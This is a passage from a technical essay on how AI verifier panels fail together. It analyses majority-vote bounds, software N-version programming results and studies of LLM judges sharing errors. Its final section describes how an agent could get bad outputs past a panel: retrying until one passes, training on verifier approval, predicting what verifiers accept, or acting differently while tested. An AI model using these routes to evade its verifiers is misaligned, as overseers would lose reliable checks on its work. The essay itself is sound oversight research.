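In a very large panel, v approaches r × m(1 − m), which is 0.034 when the miss rate is 20% and the correlation is 0.21. The bound is then 0.034 / (0.034 + 0.09), or 27%. So even with thousands of verifiers, the bound doesn't rule out a majority vote missing more bad outputs than a single verifier, which misses 20%.

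Suppose each verifier misses the hardest 27% of bad outputs slightly more than half the time and the rest 9% of the time. The average miss rate is still 20%, and the correlation is 0.21. On every hard output, a very large panel will have slightly more misses than catches, so the majority will be wrong on all of them, whereas a single verifier would catch almost half.

The next table compares this case with the other kinds of dependence. Every verifier misses 20% of bad outputs, and the correlation is 0.21 in every row except the first.

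| How the misses overlap | All five miss | Majority of five misses | Majority of a very large panel misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.032% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Common blind spot | 5.0% | 7.9% | 5% |
| One-factor Gaussian model | 1.3% | 12.9% | 8.5% |
| 27% of bad outputs are near coin tosses | 0.85% | 14.0% | 27% |

The blind spot is the worst of these patterns when the panel must be unanimous, but the mildest of the three correlated ones when a majority is enough. The correlation alone therefore isn't enough to determine which acceptance rule is safer.

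*Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) writes the bound in terms of quantities that an evaluator can count. With T for the average rate at which two randomly drawn verifiers both miss,

Pr(majority misses) ≤ (T − m²) / (T − m + ¼)

The draws are with replacement, so the calculation for a small panel must include each verifier paired with itself. For five verifiers from the blind-spot example, this raises the bound to 40%, although their majority misses 7.9%. The bound falls when the verifiers are more accurate or disagree more often, so *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) recommends trading one off against the other.

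A cruder limit applies whatever the correlation between errors. The majority vote's error rate is at most twice the panel members' average error rate, because at least half of them must be wrong each time the vote fails. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) notes that contrived examples reach this limit, but also reports a condition under which voting always helps. Informally, cases where most members are right must be more common than cases where most are wrong, in a comparison that covers near-even splits as well as lopsided ones.

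### Programs written separately still fail together

Building verifiers separately, with no shared code and no contact between the teams, may not prevent shared errors. Software engineers hoped that separate development would prevent them in N-version programming, where several teams each write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output.

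John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of this idea in 1986. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial of one million tests. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

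Systems of three programs with a majority vote were nevertheless ten times as reliable on average as single programs, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*. But some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

Critics questioned whether students were a fair substitute for professional developers. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) adds a technical reason why this task may have been close to a worst case. The program combines many conditions with a logical OR, which is true if any of them is true, so an error in one condition doesn't affect the result if another condition is true. Two programs with unrelated faults can therefore give correct results on most inputs and fail on the same few, those where every other condition is false. If the correct result is false on 1% of inputs,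 this effect alone makes joint failures about 100 times as common as independence would predict.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Agents using models from several companies wrote programs to the original specification in three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 of the million main tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures had the same cause. The task requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but programs by several agents, in all three languages, computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

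Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting rare bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. More than half of the single programs never failed, so voting could not improve on a typical program.

### Varying difficulty is enough

Failures would coincide even without shared influences, such as the habits students may pick up from the same courses or the training data language models may have in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, using a model in which each program is a separate random draw from all the programs that developers might write.

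Their example uses two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and someone picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 26% of the time, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². The coins don't influence each other, but seeing one land tails makes it more likely that the 60% condition holds.

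For a panel, the condition is the bad output to be checked. Let θ(x) be its difficulty, the share of all verifiers the developers might have built that would miss output x. Two separately built verifiers both miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all bad outputs, with E for the average, this becomes

Pr(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the value independence would give. The second is the variance of difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if practically all bad outputs are equally hard to spot. Since some errors are easier to spot than others, independence almost never holds. This is true even when average difficulty is low, because independence depends only on how much difficulty varies.

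Littlewood and colleagues work through a case with five possible inputs in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as independence would predict.

In the running example, the joint miss rate can be higher than independence predicts even without a common blind spot. Suppose half of the bad outputs are easy, and each verifier misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard, and each verifier misses 35%. Each verifier still misses 20% overall, and the verifiers decide independently on any given output. The chance that all five miss a bad output is the average of 0.05⁵ and 0.35⁵, or 0.26%, about eight times the 0.03% expected if misses were independent overall. A common blind spot is the extreme case, in which the miss rate on some outputs is 100%.

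Eckhardt and Lee also show that as a majority panel grows, it eventually gets every input with a difficulty below one half right and every input with a difficulty above one half wrong. In one of their examples, failures fell until there were seven programs and then rose as more joined. The first additions mostly fixed errors on easy inputs, while later ones mostly made errors on hard inputs more certain. Condorcet's theorem requires only an average error rate below one half from independent voters, but that is not enough here, because a larger panel can still fail more often than a smaller one. This cannot happen if no input has a difficulty above one half, or if inputs at any given distance above one half are no more common than inputs at the same distance below it.

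Even when voting works, it takes more programs than it would if their failures were independent. In another example, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than a tenth of programs fail. Getting the majority's failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs. If failures were independent, five would be enough. Eckhardt and Lee acknowledge that the difficulty distributions in these examples are guesses, since they had no data to estimate them from. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe shared failures, because the chance of one varies from input to input.

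### Methods that differ on purpose

The result assumes that the developers build all the verifiers by the same process, so that the same outputs are hard for each of them. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They let each development method have its own difficulty function. For one verifier built by method A and another built by method B, the chance that both miss is

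Pr(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance between the two difficulties. It is negative if the outputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if they were independent.

In the earlier example, a verifier built by method A misses 5% of one half of the bad outputs and 35% of the other half. Two such verifiers would both miss 6.25% of all bad outputs, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. If method B reverses these rates, one verifier of each kind would both miss 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75%.

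Mixing methods can help a unanimous panel even if the covariance is positive. Both checkers in a mixed pair miss at a rate of E[θ_A × θ_B], which can't exceed the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²], the joint miss rates for two A's and two B's. But it can exceed the lower of those two rates, so if method B is much less accurate than method A, two A's may be the better pair despite their shared weaknesses.

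Negative covariance does occur. Bishop describes two faults in separately written reactor-protection programs. One could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so no input could trigger both. Littlewood and colleagues still see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, because nobody knows the difficulty functions in advance. They also reject multiplying two failure rates of one in a thousand to claim one in a million, and conclude that someone has to measure the combined system's performance.

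Keeping developers apart can also have drawbacks. Airbus used deliberately different software versions in the flight controls of its A320. Boeing decided against this for its 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

With a majority vote, using verifiers from different methods can let more bad outputs through. In a hypothetical case, three kinds of error each make up 10% of bad outputs, and each of three methods produces verifiers that miss a different two of the three kinds. Every verifier therefore misses 20% of bad outputs. If all three verifiers on a panel come from the same method, their majority also misses 20%. If one comes from each method, each of these errors is missed by two of the three verifiers, so the majority misses 30%. If all three had to approve, the mixed panel would catch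 every error.

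## How often AI verifiers fail together

Researchers have used two kinds of studies to measure how often real models fail together. In judging studies, models assess someone else's work, as a verifier does. In answering studies, models answer questions themselves and the researchers compare their mistakes. Answering studies are much larger, because public leaderboards already hold the answers of hundreds of models, but they are less direct evidence about panels, since a model that can't solve a problem may still notice an error in a proposed solution.

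### Judging studies

Li and Hai ran the experiment closest to a panel of verifiers. They gave 28 language models 1,557 items to approve or reject across four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to arithmetic problems, reviewing short programs, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Half of the arithmetic solutions contained a planted error, and 157 of the 357 programs contained a change that made them fail an official test. Each model judged every item four times, once at the minimum randomness setting and three times at a higher one, for a total of 174,384 votes.

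Li and Hai calculated latent correlations, the ρ of the Gaussian model, separately for good and bad items. Repeated votes by one model were almost copies, with a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking a majority of three such votes barely reduced the harm from errors. Among open-weight models (which anyone can download) from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. After adjusting for capability and task, they found no clear effect of sharing a family on the correlation for bad items.

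In the running example, five verifiers each miss 20% of bad outputs. If their errors follow the Gaussian model with a latent correlation of 0.6, all five miss the same bad output 3.6% of the time, over 100 times the 0.032% expected if their errors were independent. A majority of the five misses 16% of bad outputs, so a majority vote has only a fifth fewer misses than a single verifier.

The correlations varied widely around these averages. Nine-tenths of the cross-family correlations lay between about 0.24 and 0.85. If each verifier is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of an unlimited number of them would make 21% as many errors as a single verifier at the low end and 90% as many at the high end. The figures also leave out pairs in which one model approved or rejected nearly everything, because such votes contain too little information to estimate a correlation. Planted errors may also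 be easier or harder to spot than the ones an agent makes by itself.

Kohli tested nine judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences. A hundred people had labelled each pair, choosing among the same three labels as the judges, and their most common choice counted as correct. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of pairs. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs; with independent errors, the expected number is less than one.

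On three other datasets, including one where judges pick the better of two chatbot answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. The effective number of judges stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 throughout. Rewording the instructions hardly changed that number, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between them from 0.39 to 0.46. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the majority vote on the main dataset slightly more accurate.

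Knowing which company made each judge did little to predict which judges would err together. The two OpenAI models' errors had a correlation of 0.44, but those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from different companies, had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard pairs.

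Some of these shared errors may not be real mistakes, because the questions have no clear answer. On 22 of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the people who labeled the pair had chosen the "correct" label. A panel of verifiers would face fewer such questions when checking a proof than when judging the tone of an email.

A third study, *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), made the judges' task easier by giving them a reference answer or worked solution. Sixteen small models judged whether solutions written by two other language models were right. The best judge agreed with an automatic checker 89.55% of the time. The researchers then formed all ten possible three-judge juries from the top five judges, and the best jury reached 89.61%. That gain of 0.06 points is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.12 points on either figure. Letting the judges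 debate made them worse. The best debate was among copies of one model, and it ended 0.8 points below that model working alone. The best debate among different models ended 3.3 points below its strongest member.

A judge given the answer doesn't need to solve the problem, so shared gaps in knowledge can't fully explain why juries gained so little. Mistakes by the automatic checker may also be a cause. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that it may misread unusual formatting in a small fraction of cases, and each such mistake would count as an error by every judge that read the solution correctly.

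### Two coefficients for the same votes

Kohli's average correlation of 0.39 is not directly comparable with Li and Hai's 0.6 because the studies used different coefficients. Kohli used phi, the ordinary correlation between errors scored as 1 or 0. Li and Hai used the tetrachoric coefficient, which estimates the correlation between the Gaussian model's hidden scores from the votes.

Cutting a continuous score into "right" and "wrong" throws information away, so phi is smaller than the tetrachoric coefficient whenever errors are positively correlated. The gap also depends on how common errors are. The table shows the phi that results from the same tetrachoric correlation of 0.6:

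| Error rate of each judge | Tetrachoric | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 32% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 2% | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Kohli's judges were wrong on 32% of pairs on average. At that error rate, Li and Hai's figure corresponds to a phi of 0.40, almost the same as Kohli's 0.39. The match is partly luck, since the tasks and models differed and Kohli pooled items with different correct labels. Still, the two studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest.

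The table also shows that a low phi between very accurate verifiers is weak evidence that they err independently. If two verifiers each miss 2% of bad outputs and have a phi of 0.22, their hidden scores are as strongly correlated as those of two verifiers that each miss half of bad outputs and have a phi of 0.41.

The formula for the effective number of verifiers needs phi, because that number depends on the variance of actual votes, while the Gaussian error floor needs the tetrachoric coefficient. Using Li and Hai's 0.6 in the formula for the effective number would limit any panel to the equivalent of 1.7 independent verifiers, when the correct limit at a 20% miss rate is 2.7.

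The opposite mistake, using phi where a Gaussian model needs the tetrachoric correlation, can cause a far larger error. For 67 models answering mathematics problems, Chen found an average phi of 0.53 and an average tetrachoric correlation of 0.78. A Gaussian model predicts that all 67 fail together on 2.1% of problems if it uses the tetrachoric correlation, but on only 0.16% if it uses phi. They actually failed together on 5.2%, so using phi turns a 2.5-fold underestimate into a 32-fold one. An earlier version of Chen's analysis made this mistake.

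### Answering studies

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which draws on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a set of CVs. It measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the average was 60%. Each question has three wrong options, so picking among them at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and harder questions, most of them with ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% at random. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard was above the random rate.

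In the CV test, 20 models rated how well 60 candidates fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers rated a quarter of the pairs by hand. The differences between the models' ratings and the human ratings were again strongly correlated across models, although people can reasonably disagree about who suits a job.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. Two accurate models also agreed in their mistakes more often than two weak ones, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they had the data, architecture and size. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An operator who put both on a panel, believing them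 to be independent, would in effect have had one verifier.

Goel and colleagues looked at the relation between accuracy and shared mistakes more closely. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement says little. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts this chance agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

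The agreement measure is 0 for models that agree only as often as their accuracy implies and 1 for models that always agree. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option rather than only its top choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This matters for panels because people rely on AI verifiers most when they find the work hard to check themselves, which is also when they are likely to choose the most capable models.

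Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that raters liked better, may be one cause of correlated errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same model from before and after this training. Each version chose between a true and a false answer on sets of 50 questions from a benchmark about popular misconceptions. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the errors of separate runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80. In a 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75, while accuracy improved from 68% to 78%. These correlations are between runs of one model, so they don't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike.

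The table puts the measured correlations side by side.

| Study | Task | Coefficient | One model, repeated | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai | Approve or reject | Tetrachoric | 1.00 (median) | about 0.6 |
| Kohli | Label sentence pairs | Phi | not measured | 0.39 |
| Begin and colleagues | Choose the true answer | Phi | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Chen | Solve mathematics problems | Phi | not measured | 0.53 |
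| Chen | Solve mathematics problems | Tetrachoric | not measured | 0.78 |

Pairwise figures can't determine how often a whole panel fails, so Chen counted the problems that every model got wrong. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Adding a weak model can't raise this figure, because a problem stops counting as soon as any model solves it. All the models also failed on 13 of 298 problems from a harder mathematics set. A group of 18 models all failed on five of 63 difficult programming problems.

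These counts are small, so a few faulty answer keys would change them noticeably. Grading errors can change them too. Chen's first grading program misread the answers of long-winded models, which shifted one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and Chen had to regrade everything.

The Gaussian prediction fell further short as the pool grew. It had no shortfall for two models, because it was fitted to pairs, but was too low by a factor of 2.5 for all 67. For a panel of five verifiers, the Gaussian estimate is probably still too low, but by a smaller factor.

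Chen's most informative test changed only the format of the questions. When the models could choose among listed options, each of 79 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options and required free-form answers, every model failed on the same 10 questions, or 12.7%. Multiple-choice questions give each model a fair chance of guessing right, and with dozens of models, at least one usually does. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice leaderboards, but agents mostly produce free-form work.

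Chen's pool includes models from as late as mid-2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, while Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025. If the trend Goel and colleagues found has continued, newer models will share more of their mistakes, but an operator would have to measure this for the models it uses.

### From answering to judging

Suppose a verifier checks an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing. It then misses an error only if it makes the same one:

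Miss rate = Pr(verifier's own answer is wrong, given that the agent's is wrong) × Pr(both give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

If a verifier answers the same question as the agent and compares the answers, its miss rate can be calculated directly from studies of how models answer questions. For example, if the verifier fails on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the verifier misses 30% of the agent's errors. If both picked at random among three wrong options when they failed, it would miss about 17%.

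*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examines this case with real answers, using one strong model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. A solve-and-compare verifier therefore does worst with an agent more capable than itself, because it raises false alarms on problems that the agent got right and it got wrong.

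Goel and colleagues found that AI judges tend to approve more answers from models similar to themselves, even when the judges read the work. They had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to about 8,700 questions, without an answer key. Separately, they measured how similar each judge's multiple-choice answers were to each model's. The average correlation between similarity and approval was 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since better models are both more often right and more similar to good judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

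In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged free-text answers and approved 71% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was better, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. If Qwen2.5-7B was no more accurate in free text, at least 30 of the 71 percentage points were wrong answers, so the judge missed at least half of the smaller model's errors.

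The result is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving the cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. Still, it suggests that similarity in answering carries over to judging. It also concerns similarity between a verifier and the agent, which correlations between verifiers don't capture. A panel whose members differ a good deal from each other could still miss too much if each of them resembles the agent.

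The rates of total failure carry over less well. When every model fails on a problem, they may fail in different ways, and a verifier that would have given a different wrong answer can still reject the agent's. In Kohli's data, all nine judges got 51 sentence pairs wrong, but they all chose the same wrong label on only 29 of them. Free-form answers can be wrong in many more ways than a choice among three labels, so wrong answers are less likely to coincide, and Chen's 5.2% is not an estimate of how often 67 verifiers would all approve the same bad solution. It does show that some problems are beyond every model in the pool, and that no verifier could rely on solving those problems itself.

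### Where panels help

In other experiments, adding verifiers clearly helped. Lifshitz and colleagues used panels to choose the best of 16 candidate solutions, and accuracy generally rose with the number of verifiers. The gains over a single unchecked solution reached 10% for large models and 20% for small ones. Panels of two cheap models also improved the results of stronger models, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on competition mathematics from 68.3% to 76.3%. With 256 candidates from one of the cheap models, accuracy rose from 53% to 69%, while two rival selection methods levelled off at around 61%.

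They also compared panels of differently instructed verifiers with the best single verifier, called the same number of times. The panels did better in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. In the eighth, the panel scored six points lower on a test of 100 questions.

These results are compatible with heavily correlated errors. A panel that chooses among candidates only needs to give a correct solution more approvals than the wrong ones, so it can succeed even if all the verifiers are too lenient. A panel that must accept or reject a single output cannot make that comparison. The gains are also measured against no verification, so they include the first verifier's contribution, and even a panel with only two effective members would improve on that baseline.

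Whether a panel beats a single verifier depends on which verifier it is compared with. Kohli compares the panel with the best of nine judges, but identifying the best one requires an answer key. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel did better, on average, than a judge picked at random. A panel therefore gives an operator who can't test the verifiers beforehand some protection against choosing a poor one.

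Mixing strong and weak models can cancel the benefit of a panel. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models and found that majority voting did worse than the best member on average, by 2 percentage points on easy questions and 10 on hard ones, because the two weaker members outvoted the stronger one too often. But among models of similar accuracy, three answers from different models beat three from the best model by 2.7 points on average, and did better in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage shrank to 2 points, which could be chance.

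Kohli's panel was right only 63.1% of the time when its members were split, compared with 90.9% when they were unanimous, so an operator could use disagreement to decide which outputs to pass to a person.

Li and Hai tested how much an operator gains by accounting for correlation when choosing the acceptance rule. They estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items, chose the number of required approvals for each panel, and measured the harm on the other half. Their harm score is the percentage of good items rejected plus the percentage of bad items accepted, with the second percentage multiplied by a weight between 0.25 and 4.

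| How the panel set its threshold | Average harm |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Best threshold, using measured correlations | 50.77 |

More than four-fifths of the improvement came from accounting for how much harm each kind of error does. Accounting for correlations changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases but added only 1.7 points. An operator who ignored the votes and always accepted or always rejected, whichever did less harm, would score 75 if the five weights Li and Hai used count equally. The best panels thus removed about a third of the harm, which is useful but far from the near-certainty that independent verifiers would provide.

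### Shared errors or hard questions?

All of these studies need a baseline for how much agreement to expect from models that err independently. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that no baseline is neutral and that the choice of baseline can determine the result. The baselines used by Goel and colleagues and in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* don't account for some questions being harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee showed that such differences in difficulty are enough to make separately built programs fail together.

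Jo and colleagues reanalysed leaderboard data with a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model j gets item i right is

Pr(right) = Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates able models from weak ones. They measured how correlated the models' remaining errors were. The correlations were strongly positive without the easiness term, as in the earlier studies, but adding it shrank them sharply and made some slightly negative.

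A second experiment suggests that the shared errors are real. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so the analysis infers difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between their errors vanished because the calculation classed the questions they all got wrong as very hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly. If all available models had the same blind spot, this method would class the affected questions as hard and detect no shared errors.

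Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of errors. Such a baseline can give each question a hidden label that lists exactly which models will fail on it. Once the label is known, the outcome is fixed, so no correlation remains. An analyst therefore can't tell from the data alone how much agreement is excessive, and has to decide which causes of agreement to treat as normal.

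The paper concludes that the Helm leaderboard data can't show whether the models are independent or too similar for the method to tell. It does find evidence of shared errors on the Hugging Face leaderboard. A more detailed analysis split the models into two clusters, which matched the models' developers more closely than their subject strengths.

Kohli's study avoids the circularity by using human labels to control for difficulty. Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the 100 human labellers disagreed, estimated each judge's errors within each group, and simulated independent voting. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the 94% that independence predicts and the panel's actual 72%. With ten groups, they explained 13.5%. In another test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty. The average correlation was 0.06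 in the shuffled data and 0.39 in the real data.

This rules out the explanation that the models fail together merely because they struggle where people disagree, but some questions may still be easy for people and hard for language models in general. Kohli puts such questions in the "easy" group and counts every failure on them as a shared error, whereas the method of Jo and colleagues would count them as hard questions. Even among the 179 pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, which could reflect either shared errors or questions that are hard for language models.

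To compare the models with people, Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 given to each pair, so their votes were independent once the pair was fixed. Varying difficulty alone reduced these panels to an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, around half their nominal size. The nine language models had an effective number of 2.2 to 2.5 on the same datasets, about a quarter of their nominal size.

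Verifiers may approve the same bad outputs because they share training or because those outputs are hard to judge. For assurance, the cause mostly doesn't matter, since a panel that unanimously approves 5% of bad outputs does so either way. The cause matters when fixing the problem, because replacing one company's model with another's can help with a flaw that comes from training but not with errors that are hard for every current model to detect.

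The other half of the argument, that results depend on the set of questions, applies fully to assurance. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions within their benchmarks, but a benchmark covers a limited range. Chen's science questions went from no total failures to total failures on one in eight questions when only the format changed. When Kohli moved from one dataset of sentence pairs to another with the same three labels, the panel went from matching its best member to trailing it by 6.5 points.

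## When the agent adapts to the panel

A miss rate is an average over a particular set of bad outputs, and the rates so far come mostly from outputs that an agent produced without regard to the panel. These rates are a poor guide once someone chooses outputs because they pass. In the running example with independent misses, a bad output drawn at random has a 0.032% chance of passing all five verifiers. But suppose an agent produces thousands of bad outputs, runs each one past the panel and submits only those that pass. Every bad output it submits is one that the panel has already missed. The chance that the panel catches a submitted error falls from 99.97% to zero, even though the verifiers are as accurate as before.

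### Degrees of adaptation

For a non-adaptive agent, a joint miss rate measured on its outputs applies directly.

Selection is the mildest form of adaptation. The agent or its operator produces several candidates and submits one that the panel approves, or the one it scores highest, as Lifshitz and colleagues did. The agent doesn't change, so selection can only turn up errors that the agent would sometimes make anyway.

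Training goes further because it changes what the agent produces. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the agent tries several answers to each question, and the model is then updated to make the higher-reward answers more likely. If the reward is the verifiers' approval, errors the verifiers miss become more common, and the next round of training starts from the updated model.

Finally, an agent may be able to predict what its verifiers will approve, perhaps because it knows their instructions or recognises the models they run on. It may then need only one try, so limiting the number of tries would not contain it. Recent models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, so such an agent could also behave differently while people measure the panel's error rates.

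### How many tries a panel can withstand

The effect of selection is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Suppose the agent has no good answer to a task and tries N bad candidates, each an independent draw from its bad outputs. With b for the panel's joint miss rate, each candidate fails with probability 1 − b, and all N fail with probability (1 − b)ᴺ. Therefore

Pr(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − b)ᴺ

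When b is small, this probability is close to N × b at first and approaches 1 as N grows. The table applies the formula to the running example, with every verifier required to approve.

| Bad candidates tried | Five verifiers, independent misses | Twelve verifiers, independent misses | Any number of verifiers, 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032% | 0.0000004% | at least 5% |
| 20 | 0.64% | 0.000008% | at least 64% |
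| 1,000 | 27% | 0.0004% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.41% | almost 100% |

If misses are independent, adding verifiers is an efficient defence. To keep the risk below ε over N tries, b must be no more than about ε/N. A panel of n verifiers that each miss a share m has b = mⁿ, so it needs

n ≥ ln(N/ε) / ln(1/m)

For a 1% risk over a million tries, this gives 11.4, so twelve verifiers are enough. Each extra verifier lets the panel withstand five times as many tries. But twelve verifiers, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would reject 46% of good outputs.

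If the verifiers share a 5% blind spot, adding more of them cannot lower the chance of passing below 5% per try, and 14 tries give a better than even chance that at least one passes. Majority rule is about as weak even when the verifiers miss independently, because each try then has a 5.8% chance of passing and 12 tries give a better than even chance.

Retrying does much less harm when the agent can also produce good outputs. If each try is a fresh draw and the agent keeps trying until something passes, the output that passes is as likely to be bad as any other output the panel approves. With independent misses, that chance is 1 in 22,000 if 10% of the agent's attempts are bad, however many tries the agent may take. It rises to 29% if only one attempt in 1,000 is good. Retrying is therefore most dangerous on tasks that the agent can rarely or never do. An operator can reduce the danger by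 capping the number of tries, as Auto-review does.

The formula also doesn't account for the fact that attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. If the blind spot covers every bad output on 5% of tasks and none on the rest, 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen task succeed about 14% of the time, because most tasks have no blind spot to find. An agent that deliberately varies its attempts could succeed more often than one that draws them at random.

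### When the panel gives scores

Many panels score candidates instead of approving or flagging them, and the system submits the candidate with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on how misleading that top score can be. They split the panel's average score for a candidate into its true quality, an offset that is the same for every candidate on the task, and an error that varies between candidates. The overstatement is the score minus the true quality. If the system picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, then

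Expected overstatement ≤ offset + √(2v ln K)

Here v measures how widely the panel's average error can vary. The theorem assumes that this error averages zero and that large values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. In symbols, the average of exp(λ × error) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ.

The chosen candidate's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors. For any positive λ, exp(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ × error) over all the candidates. The assumption implies that this sum averages at most K × exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2. This expression is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K / v), which gives the bound.

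Shared errors affect the bound through v. If the verifiers' errors are normally distributed with the same variance σ², then v = σ²/k, where k is the effective number of verifiers. The next table gives the bound without the offset, in units of σ, the standard deviation of one verifier's error.

| Panel | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
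| Five verifiers, independent errors | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Five verifiers, correlation 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Unlimited verifiers, correlation 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates the agent searches, and is only 41% higher for a million than for a thousand. Correlation between verifiers limits how far adding more of them can lower it. With a correlation of 0.4, an unlimited panel checking 1,000 candidates has the same bound as five independent verifiers checking a million.

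This growth is slow, but in the yes-or-no calculation a blind spot let a bad output through after a few dozen tries. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about large errors. A rare kind of output that every verifier greatly overrates adds little to the measured variance, but a long search will find it. Afrin and Shihab therefore warn that measuring how the verifiers' errors vary together doesn't establish the condition their theorem needs.

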